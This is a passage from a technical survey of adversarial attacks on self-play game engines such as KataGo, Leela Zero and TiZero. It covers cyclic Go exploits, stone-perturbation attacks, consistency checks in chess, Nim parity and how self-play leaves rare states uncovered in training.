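The cyclic adversary also won some games against two other engines that had learned by self-play, which suggests that the weakness does not come from a quirk of KataGo's weights. Wang and colleagues tested it without further training, and it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF 80,000, and Wang and colleagues expect both to play better than any human at those settings.

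The exact win rates are uncertain because the adversary won so few games. They are far below the 97% it reached against KataGo, but even the best human players almost never beat these engines, and the adversary plays like a beginner. The adversary was also handicapped because its search still modelled the opponent as KataGo, so it repeatedly predicted moves that the other engines did not make.

The misjudgement seems to transfer to other engines much better than the adversary's play does. Wu gave test positions with loops to Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another independent copy of the AlphaZero method, and found that all of them misjudged the loops as badly as KataGo did. Some engines may avoid the trap by accident because they choose different moves when several are almost equally good, but Wu thinks the adversary's win rates were low more because nobody had trained it against those engines.

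People can carry out the attack too, which is further evidence that it depends on a concept. Pelrine learned it by studying the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues describe his method roughly as follows:

1. Set up a small group, and let or lure the engine into surrounding it. The engine's surrounding stones form the loop.
2. Surround the loop from outside.
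3. Make the capture certain before the engine notices the danger.
4. Throughout, hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest engine then available to play on the KGS server. He also beat it when it started with three, five and nine extra stones. With nine extra stones, a human professional would win practically every game against any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions per move. Other players have since repeated the attack on engines including ELF, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

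Attacks on image classifiers also transfer between networks, so transfer alone does not distinguish the two kinds of failure. The cyclic attack differs because it transfers as a plan that a person can adapt to a new board and a new opponent. A perturbation is a long list of pixel changes that a computer has to calculate, and nobody could learn to draw a new one by hand from a few examples.

Transfer between these engines also doesn't establish the cause, because they have a lot in common. Those with public designs combine a convolutional network with AlphaZero-style self-play, and either could be responsible.

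### An engine without convolutions

When someone asked whether a different kind of network would avoid the problem, Wu said that he had no idea and that nobody he knew had tried it in Go. Tseng and colleagues later tried it by replacing the convolutional core of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and lets each patch get information directly from any other in every layer. Information no longer has to travel point by point, so this design removes the limit that Wu's explanation starts with.

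The new network had 16 layers and patches of two by two points, and kept KataGo's inputs and output layers. It learned by self-play, with no data from convolutional engines. Training took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 GPU. Tseng and colleagues estimate that at 32,768 visits per move the engine plays just below the level of the strongest human ever, and at 65,536 it plays above that level. It won two of three games against professionals.

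The new engine had the same weakness. The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the new engine at 512 visits. After further training against the new engine, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. That training took a lot of compute, 409 GPU-days compared with 563 for the engine itself. But Pelrine also beat the new engine at 65,536 visits by playing a cyclic attack by hand. *Vision transformer*, a page on the Go researchers' website, describes that game move by move.

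Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional engine with the same settings, as a control. The adversary trained against the transformer was highly effective against this engine too, so the weakness it exploited was not peculiar to transformers. Both engines became vulnerable early in training, and further training made them both stronger and more vulnerable. The convolutional engine became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer, so transformers may be slightly more robust at a given skill level. Tseng and colleagues also mention concurrent work in which a hybrid of the two designs resisted loop positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, though not completely.

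Tseng and colleagues conclude that a slightly deeper transformer would probably not help, but do not rule out a much deeper one or some other design. If 16 layers were too few for the reasoning that a loop requires, even with every patch able to reach every other, the transformer should do better on small boards, where loops are shorter and there is less to take in. The adversary still beat it on 13-by-13 boards, much as the original adversary beat KataGo on boards of 12 by 12 and larger. The engine also misjudged, at 512 visits, a loop position that Tseng and colleagues built by hand on an 11-by-11 board.

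*Vision transformer* claims that the result "rules out CNN backbones as the root cause" of the weakness (CNN stands for convolutional neural network). The experiment shows that an engine can have the weakness without a convolutional core, but convolution may still play a part in KataGo's case. Wu's explanation is that the correct rule is hard for the network to learn and that the training data hardly ever requires it. The experiment tested only the first part of this explanation, because the transformer learned from self-play games in which dangerous loops were presumably as rare as in KataGo's. The transformer may have learned its own wrong rule, by double counting or in some other way.

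Tseng and colleagues name two remaining possible causes, AlphaZero-style training and deep learning in general. They lean towards the first because an engine that only plays an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way may have little incentive to explore unusual positions. The two causes are hard to separate with existing engines, which all use both. Training a network on human games instead of self-play would not separate them either if Wu is right about professional games, because the network would see hardly any dangerous loops. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that the two causes could also combine. A network that cannot easily learn the right response would learn a series of inferior ones, and self-play would cycle among them.

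*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) suggests that keeping track of liberties is difficult even without self-play. It tested a language model on atari, the Go term for a group with one liberty left, using pairs of positions with a local difference that made the same move put a group in atari in only one of them. The model got both positions right in only 14.6% of pairs. In 58.1%, it answered "atari" both times, which suggests that it recognises the look of a group with few liberties without reliably counting them. It was also less accurate on larger groups. The test does not show that the model would misjudge loops, and the model is not a strong Go engine, so the result is only weak evidence for a general limit of deep learning.

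### Ladders and other known blind spots

Go networks have trouble with ladders as well as loops. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps escaping by one step, so the stones run diagonally across the board. Each side has only one sensible move at each turn. The ladder ends when the fleeing stones reach the edge or enemy stones and are captured, or reach friendly stones and escape. It can run for dozens of moves, and a single stone on the far side of the board can decide the result.

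Beginners learn ladders early, but Wang and colleagues report that many engines struggle with them, sometimes even when they search thousands of positions per move. KataGo avoids the problem because a hand-written program works out which stones a ladder can capture and gives the network the result as an input. This fix requires developers to know about the weakness in advance, and nobody had written such a program for loops.

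Ladders are a useful comparison because players have to consider them in many ordinary games, so rarity is a less convincing explanation for why networks might misjudge them. If networks still learn ladders badly, part of the difficulty must lie in the rule, which requires following a long chain of steps without a mistake.

Other weaknesses look more like gaps in the training data. The "flying dagger" is a complicated opening pattern in which a player must find unusual moves to avoid falling behind. KataGo learned it from positions that Wu's project added to its training. The transformer engine trained without those positions, and it lost the one game against the professional Ryan Li in which the pattern appeared. It won the rematch, in which Li agreed to avoid the pattern.

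*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) gives another likely example, involving a rare tactic called ishinoshita. A player using this tactic lets the opponent capture several stones, then captures some of the opponent's in return. In a problem where Black can live this way, an AlphaZero-style network gave White a value of 0.99, where 1 is the best possible. The study suggests that such patterns may be too uncommon in the training data.

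### The parity rule in Nim

Go is too complex for anyone to write down the correct rule for every position, so it's difficult to say exactly what a Go engine has failed to learn. Nim is simple enough that we can write the rule down. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

The winning rule depends on parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, the player to move loses against perfect play if every column has an even number of ones, and can win otherwise. For example, heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11 in binary, so both columns have two ones and the player to move loses. Taking one counter from the largest heap leaves 01, 10 and 10. The right-hand column now has a single one, so the player to move can win.

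Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, starting from heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on. They used a recurrent network, which reads the heaps in sequence, because such a network can in theory compute parity. They could check every evaluation against the exact rule. The value network judged about 90% of positions correctly with five heaps and a little over 60% with six. With seven heaps, it did no better than guessing, even though the program searched more before each move than in the smaller games.

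Search could not compensate for this, because the policy network was also close to random with seven heaps and gave little guidance. In chess, search can often correct a similar error. Zhou and Riis built a chess position that works like a small game of Nim and gave it to Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine trained by self-play. The engine's policy network gave a 50.4% probability to a losing move and 20.7% to the winning one, but search corrected the error after examining a few positions.

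Parity is difficult to learn gradually because hiding even a small part of the heaps in Nim can leave a player with no information about the result. In Go or chess, a player who can see most of the board usually has a fair idea of who is ahead. Errors in the training data make learning harder, because self-play labels every position with the result of the game, and many of those labels are wrong if both sides play badly. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) notes that this randomness in rewards can mislead an agent, and that mastering Nim requires learning parity perfectly. Zhou and Riis accept that wrong labels contribute, but mainly blame the difficulty neural networks have in representing parity.

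Wrong labels might also let the mistake about loops persist. If neither copy of the engine detects that a loop can be captured, the loop survives, and the game's result trains the network to evaluate the position as safe.

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion wins or draws against any opponent from the standard starting position, often by steering the game towards familiar situations, while an expert finds the best move in every legal position. For example, in Nim with one heap of two and a hundred heaps of one, the first player wins by removing the heap of two, after which neither side has a real choice. A program can therefore become a champion by memorising one move. To be an expert, it would need to play correctly when the heap of two remains beside any number of single counters, which requires working out whether that number is odd or even. KataGo meets neither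 standard, since the cyclic adversary starts from an empty board and leads it into positions it misjudges.

Networks make opposite errors in response to small changes in Nim and on Go boards with loops. In Nim, removing one counter can reverse the correct answer, and a network that has not learned parity responds too little or in the wrong way. Changing one stone on a Go board with a loop can sharply change KataGo's evaluation even though the correct answer stays the same. Making a network less sensitive to small changes might therefore help with loops, but it would make the error in Nim worse.

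## Small changes to the board: perturbation attacks on game engines

An adversarial policy has to play a whole game against an engine to reach a position that the engine misjudges. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, instead edited the position directly, much as an attacker edits the pixels of an image. They started from positions that Go engines handle correctly, added one or two stones that should make no difference, and looked for boards on which the engine then made a serious mistake. KataGo was one of their targets, so researchers have now tried both kinds of attack on the same engine.

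One of their examples comes from a game that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Black can kill some white stones by playing on the bottom edge, and KataGo with 50 visits finds this move. After Lan and colleagues add one stone on the top edge and one on the bottom edge, KataGo plays elsewhere to save four of its own stones, a move worth much less. Amateur players can see that this is a mistake.

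### Deciding that a stone makes no difference

Since a single stone can decide a game of Go, Lan and colleagues needed a way to check that an altered board still had the same correct answer. They used a stronger engine as an examiner, namely KataGo's 40-block network with 800 visits. Let V(s) be the examiner's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the player to move will win from board s. An altered board s′ counts as equivalent to s if the same player is to move and

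|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1

In the one-stone attack, one player adds a stone and the other passes, so the turn comes back to the same player. In the two-stone attack, each player adds a stone, and each stone must also be "meaningless" on its own, changing the examiner's estimate by no more than 0.1 compared with a pass. The attack uses only points that the network predicts will firmly belong to one side at the end of the game. A stone there usually wastes a turn, which people can check quickly.

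The added stones might mislead the examiner too, especially when the target is also KataGo. To guard against this, the examiner also evaluates the altered board after the move it rated best on the original board, and uses whichever of the two estimates is better for the player to move.

An attack can target the engine's estimate of who is winning or its choice of move. Let v be the target's own estimate. The value attack succeeds if

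|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ η

where η is 0.5 in the easier tests and 0.7 in the harder ones. For the move attack, a change of move is not enough, because many positions have several good moves. The target's move on the original board must be good on both boards, and its move on the altered board must be bad on both, costing at least η in winning chances by the examiner's estimate.

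Both definitions require the engine to be right about the original board. This matters for identifying causes, because an engine that handles the original board has already learned most of what it needs for the altered one.

### Searching a game for a bad board

A stone is either present or absent, so the attacker can't follow a gradient in tiny steps as with pixels. The alternative is to try combinations of stones, and an average game offers about 600,000 candidate boards. Lan and colleagues used two shortcuts:

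1. They worked backwards from the end of the game. A move that still gains something late in the game would normally have gained something earlier too, so once the search finds that a move is not meaningless, it can skip that move at earlier positions.
2. They ruled out most boards without consulting the examiner again. If an altered board is equivalent to the original and also fools the target's estimate by η, then |v(s′) − V(s)| must be at least η − 0.1. Checking this takes one quick evaluation by the target, and it removes more than 99% of candidates.

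The method is usually more than a hundred times faster than brute-force search. It stops at the first success, and one bad board anywhere in a game counts as a success for that game.

The reported success rates are therefore shares of games, not positions, and a game has about 300 positions. This is a much weaker result than the usual one for classifiers, where attacks succeed on nearly every image. For the easier move attack on KataGo's network, the search had to try about 128,000 altered boards per game on average, so most meaningless stones evidently do no harm.

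### Engines without search

The main tests used 99 games from five sources, including professional tournaments and games between engines. The targets were KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, another research engine. When the engines played without search, the two-stone attack succeeded in the following shares of games.

| Engine | Value attack, η = 0.5 | Value attack, η = 0.7 | Move attack, η = 0.5 | Move attack, η = 0.7 |
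|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100% | 94% | 92% | 82% |
| Leela Zero | 98% | 84% | 97% | 93% |
| ELF OpenGo | 100% | 87% | 97% | 88% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 96% | 89% |

KataGo wins more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero when both use 800 visits, but its value head was easier to fool than Leela Zero's. The value attack on KataGo succeeded in 62% of games even at η = 0.9, where the estimate must swing almost from certain win to certain loss. KataGo was more robust only in its choice of move.

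The attack worked on games by players of all levels, including online amateurs. It worked least well on games in which AlphaGo Master, an earlier DeepMind engine, beat human champions. Lan and colleagues suspected that lopsided games are harder to attack because the winner is obvious and few moves can change the result. They tested this with games between KataGo and a much weaker version of itself that used five visits, and the one-stone move attack failed in all 20.

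They also tried the attack on NoGo, a game on a Go board in which captures are illegal and a player with no legal move loses. NoGo has no expert human players to judge mistakes, so they used an older kind of program that had lost all 1,000 of its games against the target. In half of the 20 games they attacked, the target's network made a mistake that this weaker program could identify.

### What search and human judges do to the results

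Searching engines are harder to attack. Lan and colleagues tested KataGo on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, with η = 0.5:

| KataGo's visits | Value attack, one stone | Value attack, two stones | Move attack, one stone | Move attack, two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
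| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

According to the paper's abstract, KataGo plays a losing move in 58% of games at 50 visits. But in the detailed results, the figure for losing moves is 68% (13 of 19 games), and 58% (11 of 19) is the figure for misjudged positions.

A very small search raised the success rate of the one-stone move attack from 84% to 100%, possibly because a searching engine's move depends on both the policy head and the value head, so an error in either can mislead it. Larger searches start to hide the errors, which is consistent with Grupen's (2023) finding in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* that search disguises failures in AlphaZero's policy and value networks.

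The tests used at most 50 visits, and KataGo needs about 128 to play better than any human. Lan and colleagues point out that DeepMind's MuZero was superhuman with 50. But nobody has shown this attack working on KataGo at superhuman strength, whereas the cyclic exploit still works at ten million visits.

Three amateurs, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, checked 100 randomly chosen examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and accepted the rest after longer thought. They also saw the engine's move on the original board as a hint, and could then tell that the new move was a losing move in every example from an engine without search, but in only 70% of the examples from engines with search. Search tends to avoid the clearest mistakes, so those that remain are subtler.

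This check is important because the examiner uses KataGo's network and so is not an independent authority. Loops show that KataGo can misjudge a position even with far more than 800 visits. For the 30% of moves that people could not confirm, the only evidence of an error is KataGo's own evaluation with more search.

### The role of the last move

Lan and colleagues noticed that many of the move attacks succeed because the network relies too heavily on the most recent move. The added stones appear as the two latest moves in the network's record of recent moves. In the example with the four black stones, the network finds the right move, even without search, if it is given the true last move of the game as the latest one.

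They used this to build a partial defence that gives the network the same board twice, once with the real order of moves and once with an earlier pair of moves placed last, and averages the two sets of move probabilities. On the AlphaGo Zero games, this cut the success rate of the move attack from 84% to 58% with one stone, and from 100% to 89% with two. Half of the average still comes from the misleading order, so the experiment does not show how many errors would remain if the network could not see the order.

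Relying on the last move looks more like a wrong rule than like the sensitivity of image classifiers. In ordinary games, the latest move is often a threat that needs an answer nearby, so a network can predict good moves fairly well by favoring moves near it. The rule fails when the latest move is pointless, which rarely happens in games between strong players. This reliance could also explain part of why search helps. As the engine looks further ahead, the pointless stones are no longer the latest moves, so the network's evaluations should become more normal.

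The explanation is better supported for the move attack than for the value attack, because Lan and colleagues did not report how the defence affected value estimates. Some of the value errors may be true input sensitivity. One could test this by checking whether the same two stones fool several separately trained engines, or whether moving each stone by one point removes the error, as with the adversarial bugs in classifiers.

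### The dispute over realism

Wang and colleagues objected that the altered input is unrealistic, because the record of recent moves implies that the engine itself chose a poor move on its previous turn. They also argued that an attacker who can force the engine to play a particular move has easier ways to win, such as making it resign or play the worst move on the board.

Lan and colleagues did not answer these points directly, but their paper gives reasons to care about such boards. People can take over a Go game from any legal position and play sensibly, so an engine that generalises well should manage this too. Boards where it fails reveal blind spots and could serve as a benchmark or training data. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to steer an engine into these positions.

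They also raised the scoring objection to the pass exploit, which was Wang and colleagues' only attack at the time. The objection does not apply to the later cyclic exploit.

The objection that there are easier ways to win is sound as a point about security, and Gilmer and colleagues made a similar point about attackers who edit images. But the objection has little bearing on causes, since a contrived input can still expose a real fault in a network.

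The objection about the recent moves is more important here. If the network uses the last move to judge what matters, a board with the same correct answer can still be a very unusual input. The added stones change the board only slightly but change the move history a lot, and the partial defence suggests that the network responds to that history. The failure therefore looks more like a gap in training coverage than a perturbation in the usual sense.

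However, KataGo may have seen a few boards with odd stones during training. According to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), its self-play games can start from slightly modified positions taken from past games, or after several moves drawn at random from the policy network.

### Chess boards that must have the same value

A test that checks an engine against a stronger one stops working when no stronger engine exists. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing positions whose values must match under the rules of chess. If an engine gives two such positions very different values, at least one of the values is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

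The tests used Leela Chess Zero with 400 visits. The table shows how often its two evaluations differed by more than a given amount, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

| Change that should leave the value alone | Positions tested | Differ by more than 0.1 | Differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
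| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large errors were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black that allowed a checkmate. Its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero after Black played it. Increasing the search eightfold, to 3,200 visits, reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

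Fluri and colleagues also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those with the largest inconsistencies. At 1,600 visits, this raised the share of rotated boards whose evaluations differ by more than 0.75 from 0.01% to as much as 0.2%, depending on the run. Errors therefore stayed rare, whereas optimisation against classifiers makes rare errors nearly certain. The two searches aren't equivalent, though, because the genetic algorithm looked for any bad position and did not try to break a given one.

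Rotation can move every piece, so it is not a small change. A network that fails this check hasn't fully learned that a chess position without pawns has no preferred direction. Training coverage probably matters too, because such positions are rare in master-level play and Fluri and colleagues generated theirs at random.

The recommended-move check comes closer to testing input sensitivity because only one piece moves. But that move can bring a hidden tactic within reach of the search, so a sudden change in the evaluation may just mean that the engine is now searching further ahead. Fluri and colleagues also found failures of every type in Stockfish, a chess engine that uses a different kind of search. They tested it both with a neural network and with an evaluation formula written by experts. Such inconsistency is therefore not specific to networks that learn by self-play.

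### Football situations that a weaker team handles better

Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, looked for bad starting situations in a simulated 11-a-side football game. Their target was TiZero, the strongest system for this game, which had trained for 45 days. Their method, MADRID, varies the positions of the ball and 20 players, and compares TiZero with 51 other policies, made up of 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots. For each situation θ, it estimates

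regret = result of the other policy against TiZero − result of TiZero against itself

A result is 1 if the policy scores, −1 if it concedes, and 0 if nobody scores within 128 time steps. Positive regret means that another policy would have done better than TiZero from the same situation. MADRID divides the field into 160 cells by the position of the ball, shifts players at random, and keeps the situation with the highest regret in each cell.

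In randomly chosen situations, TiZero did slightly better than the other policies. In about 90% of the situations that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. This figure is probably a little high, because each estimate averages only four plays of a game that involves chance, and the search keeps the highest estimates.

Many of TiZero's failures are easy to describe. It passes to teammates who are clearly offside, shoots from narrow angles, and sometimes kicks the ball into its own goal. Its players always sprint, and its defenders block opponents instead of tackling them, so an opponent can walk the ball past three of them and score.

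The slow runner seems to exploit a gap in training coverage, since a team that always sprints would rarely meet a slow opponent in self-play. Samvelyan and colleagues similarly blame overfitting to the situations and opponents met in training. The offside passes suggest that TiZero never learned the offside rule properly. The own goals are harder to classify because they might depend on a broad type of situation or on exact positions. Repeating them with every player shifted slightly would help to show which.

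### Positions that nobody has altered

An engine that fails on an unaltered position may lack the knowledge to play it. Wang and colleagues built a board by hand on which Black, to move, has several separate columns of stones and can win with a simple plan. If White plays between two columns, Black connects them; otherwise, Black connects any two. Once all the columns are joined, they surround a large white group, which Black captures. KataGo, playing both sides, loses as Black 40% of the time.

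Wang and colleagues conjecture that the plan is hard for KataGo because it requires many moves without a single mistake. If Black had to answer an illustrative 20 challenges and missed each with a probability of 2.5%, it would lose about 40% of the time, since 1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40. KataGo could therefore handle nearly every individual board correctly and still lose often, because it has no explicit rule to follow. This differs from its errors about loops, where the network is wrong for most of the game.

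Endgame puzzles give clearer evidence of missing knowledge because exact answers are available. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used a program that can solve certain endgames perfectly. On 22 puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go, a strong KataGo network chose a correct move 58% of the time without search and 74% of the time with 100 visits. With more search, up to 102,400 visits, the success rate rose and then began to fall.

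In one puzzle, KataGo never settled on the only winning move at any level of search, and gave every move it considered a winning chance below 40%. In another, it found a winning move after about 1,600 visits and later switched to a losing one, because it rated the two moves almost equally. Husna and Müller conclude that the network has not learned the correct relative values of moves in long corridors of territory, and often prefers a simple capture that is worth slightly less.

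These puzzles are decided by half a point and are difficult for people too, unlike the mistakes caused by adding two stones. More search also helped much less reliably on the puzzles than against the added stones, where 50 visits prevented a good share of the errors. This difference would be expected if the added stones cause isolated errors and the puzzles expose a gap in the network's knowledge.

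## What self-play training leaves uncovered

Several of the failures described so far happened in situations that the victim had rarely encountered in training, such as a loop on a Go board, a bystander at the edge of a map or a football opponent who walks instead of sprinting. An agent gathers its training data by acting, so its own behavior is partly why it rarely encounters such situations.

### How an agent narrows its own training data

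In self-play, a game reaches a position only if both players make the moves that lead there. Early versions of an engine play almost at random and reach many kinds of positions. As training goes on, the policy head gives less probability to moves that tended to lose, so both copies stop playing them and the positions that follow drop out of the data. An opponent who plays differently can still reach these positions. The cyclic adversary plays poor moves from the start of the game that a strong engine would rarely choose, so KataGo rarely trained on the positions that can follow from them.

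The state visitation distribution makes this precise. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, define it as

d(s) = (1 − γ) × the sum over all steps t of γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

where P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the game is in state s at step t, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Roughly, d(s) is the share of time that play spends in state s. It depends on both players' policies, so a new opponent changes d even if the victim stays the same.

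Let e(s) be the average cost of the victim's mistakes in state s. The total cost of its mistakes is then

the sum over all states s of d(s) × e(s)

Self-play reduces this sum for the distribution of states that self-play produces. An adversarial policy changes d(s) so that play spends more time in states where e(s) is large, while e(s) stays the same because the victim is frozen.

Suppose that an engine reaches a certain type of position in one self-play game in a million, and always loses from there. Fixing this weakness completely would save it at most one self-play game in a million. But if an opponent learns to force this type of position in 95% of games, the engine will lose at least 95% of its games against that opponent, even though its network hasn't changed.

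Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss this fault. A test match of 10,000 games against a normal opponent has about a 1% chance of including at least one such position. The self-play win rate would not show the fault either, because every loss for one copy is a win for the other, so the average stays at 50%.

### Engines learn common positions first

The example assumes that an engine plays rare positions badly. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, tested whether this is so in games small enough to check. They trained AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and Checkers, and counted how often each position came up. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of the nth most common position was roughly proportional to

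1 / n^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0

With α = 1, the millionth most common position comes up a millionth as often as the most common one. This pattern, Zipf's law, also describes word frequencies in natural language. It comes mostly from the branching structure of the games, since even random play produces something similar.

Neumann and Gros then compared the value head's estimates in Connect Four with a solver's exact results. The error rose steadily as positions got rarer, even though rarer positions are easier to solve. They tend to come late in the game, with fewer continuations left, and the time the solver needed fell exponentially with rarity. The networks were therefore most accurate on the positions that are hardest to calculate, apparently because they had seen them most often. Larger networks had lower errors, but their errors still rose with rarity.

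These were small networks without KataGo's architecture, and their errors rose smoothly, without the sudden collapse seen in KataGo on loops. The experiment supports the general link between rarity and error but does not explain why a few rare situations are disastrous while most are harmless.

How often a position appears in training can also affect a network that learns without self-play. Neumann and Gros cite work by Ruoss and colleagues, who trained networks on chess positions labelled by an engine. The networks solved more puzzles when every position was equally likely to be selected than when positions appeared as often as they do in human games.

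### An attacker who controls only some of the moves

In the worked example, the attacker plays every move for the victim's opponent. Liu and colleagues consider an attacker with less power, such as a hijacker who meets resistance. Let π̂ be the opponent's normal policy and π̃ the attacker's. At each step, the opponent acts according to

π(a | s) = (1 − ε) π̂(a | s) + ε π̃(a | s)

so the attacker controls a share ε of the opponent's decisions. When ε is 1, this is an ordinary adversarial policy, and when it is 0 there is no attack. The budget ε is thus a rough counterpart to the size limit in a perturbation attack. It measures how often the opponent may depart from its usual behaviour, though, and not how far the victim's input may move at any one step.

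Liu and colleagues prove two limits on what such an attacker can do. If the victim earns between 0 and 1 at each step, then

change in the victim's total reward ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

total change in the state distribution ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)

According to the paper, an attacker who controls an agent's opponent needs a large enough budget to do serious damage, whereas a small perturbation can cause a large change in a classifier's performance.

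In long games, this protection is very weak. With γ = 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps, the victim's total reward cannot exceed 100. The first limit allows a loss of up to 20 at ε = 0.001 and 200 at ε = 0.01. The second figure is more than the victim could ever earn, so the limit guarantees nothing once an attacker controls one decision in a hundred. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be loose when γ is close to 1. The contrast with classifiers also compares control of a small share of decisions with a small change to an input, so it does not show that an agent's network responds more smoothly to its input than a classifier does.

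Their experiments in RoboSumo, a wrestling game between simulated robots, bear more directly on the causes. They compared an unrestricted attacker with one restricted to ε = 0.2, chosen so that both won equally often. The restricted attacker changed the distribution of the victim's observations much less. An attacker can therefore beat these victims without taking them as far from familiar situations as the robots on the ground did in Gleave and colleagues' work.

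This counts somewhat against the idea that adversarial policies win simply by being unfamiliar to the victim. But the comparison covers whole distributions, and a few unfamiliar states could decide a match while barely changing the average. It would help to know whether the victim's decisive mistakes happened in states that were common or rare in its training.

### When self-play converges and when it goes in circles

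In theory, self-play can produce an agent that cannot be exploited. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching alone. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy is unexploitable, because even the best opponent can win no more than it would if both sides played perfectly. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. In one of them, fictitious play, each player repeatedly finds the best reply to the average of its opponent's past play.

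Practical self-play departs from this ideal in at least two ways. The learner makes small improvements with a neural network instead of finding the best reply, and it usually trains against recent copies of itself instead of its whole history. The second departure matters if the game is non-transitive. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, showed that any two-player zero-sum game between agents, if it treats both sides alike, splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Let φ(v, w) be agent v's result against agent w. In a purely transitive game, each agent has a rating f, and

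φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

Beating the latest opponent then means having a higher rating, which helps against everyone. In a purely cyclic game, each agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of a game in which an agent is a point in a disc, with coordinates (v₁, v₂), and

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

If self-play starts with the agent at (1, 0) in a disc of radius 1, the successive best replies are (0, −1), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each new version beats the previous one by the largest possible margin, but after four updates the agent is back where it started.

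Most real games have both transitive and cyclic parts. A self-play record can look like steady progress while hiding a cycle, because a cycle is visible only if all its members have played each other. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a strategy that appears inferior may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, the cyclic adversary looks like a beginner in its games against people, so KataGo would seem to gain nothing from training against it.

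Newer convergence proofs also depend on a coverage condition. Liu and colleagues prove that training a victim against an attacker that learns much faster converges, on average, to the most robust policy. The proof treats a policy as a table with a separate entry for every state, so it does not cover failures that arise when a network generalises. It also requires a limit on the ratio between how often play visits a state and how often the game starts there. If every game of Go starts from an empty board, this ratio is infinite for all later positions, and the guarantee does not apply.

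### Whether skilled play becomes transitive

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposed that games people enjoy playing are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of cycling among strategies of similar skill. The top is wide in the middle, where many styles of play beat one another in cycles, and narrow near the tip, where the better player usually wins. If so, an engine might run into these cycles early in training and get past them as it improves.

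"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" argues that cycles, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first, are longest at intermediate skill levels. It proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. A player using one of these strategies begins by placing stones on its own half of the board in a pattern that encodes an identity number, and reads the opponent's number from the other half. Both players then look up which of them should win, and the one that should lose does so on purpose. Nobody would play like this, so the proof doesn't show that long cycles affect serious players.

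The evidence for the narrow tip comes from samples of about 1,000 agents per game. Czarnecki and colleagues built these agents from standard search programs, varying the search depth and the random choices, and recorded which agents beat which. The results had the expected shape in every game that people play for enjoyment, but the Go board was only 3 by 3.

Wang and colleagues argue that their results conflict with this picture because their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and the amateurs beat the adversary. In Czarnecki and colleagues' simplest model, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. All three members of a cycle must then share a layer. That would put the strongest public Go engine in the same layer as amateurs, so the simplest model cannot describe Go.

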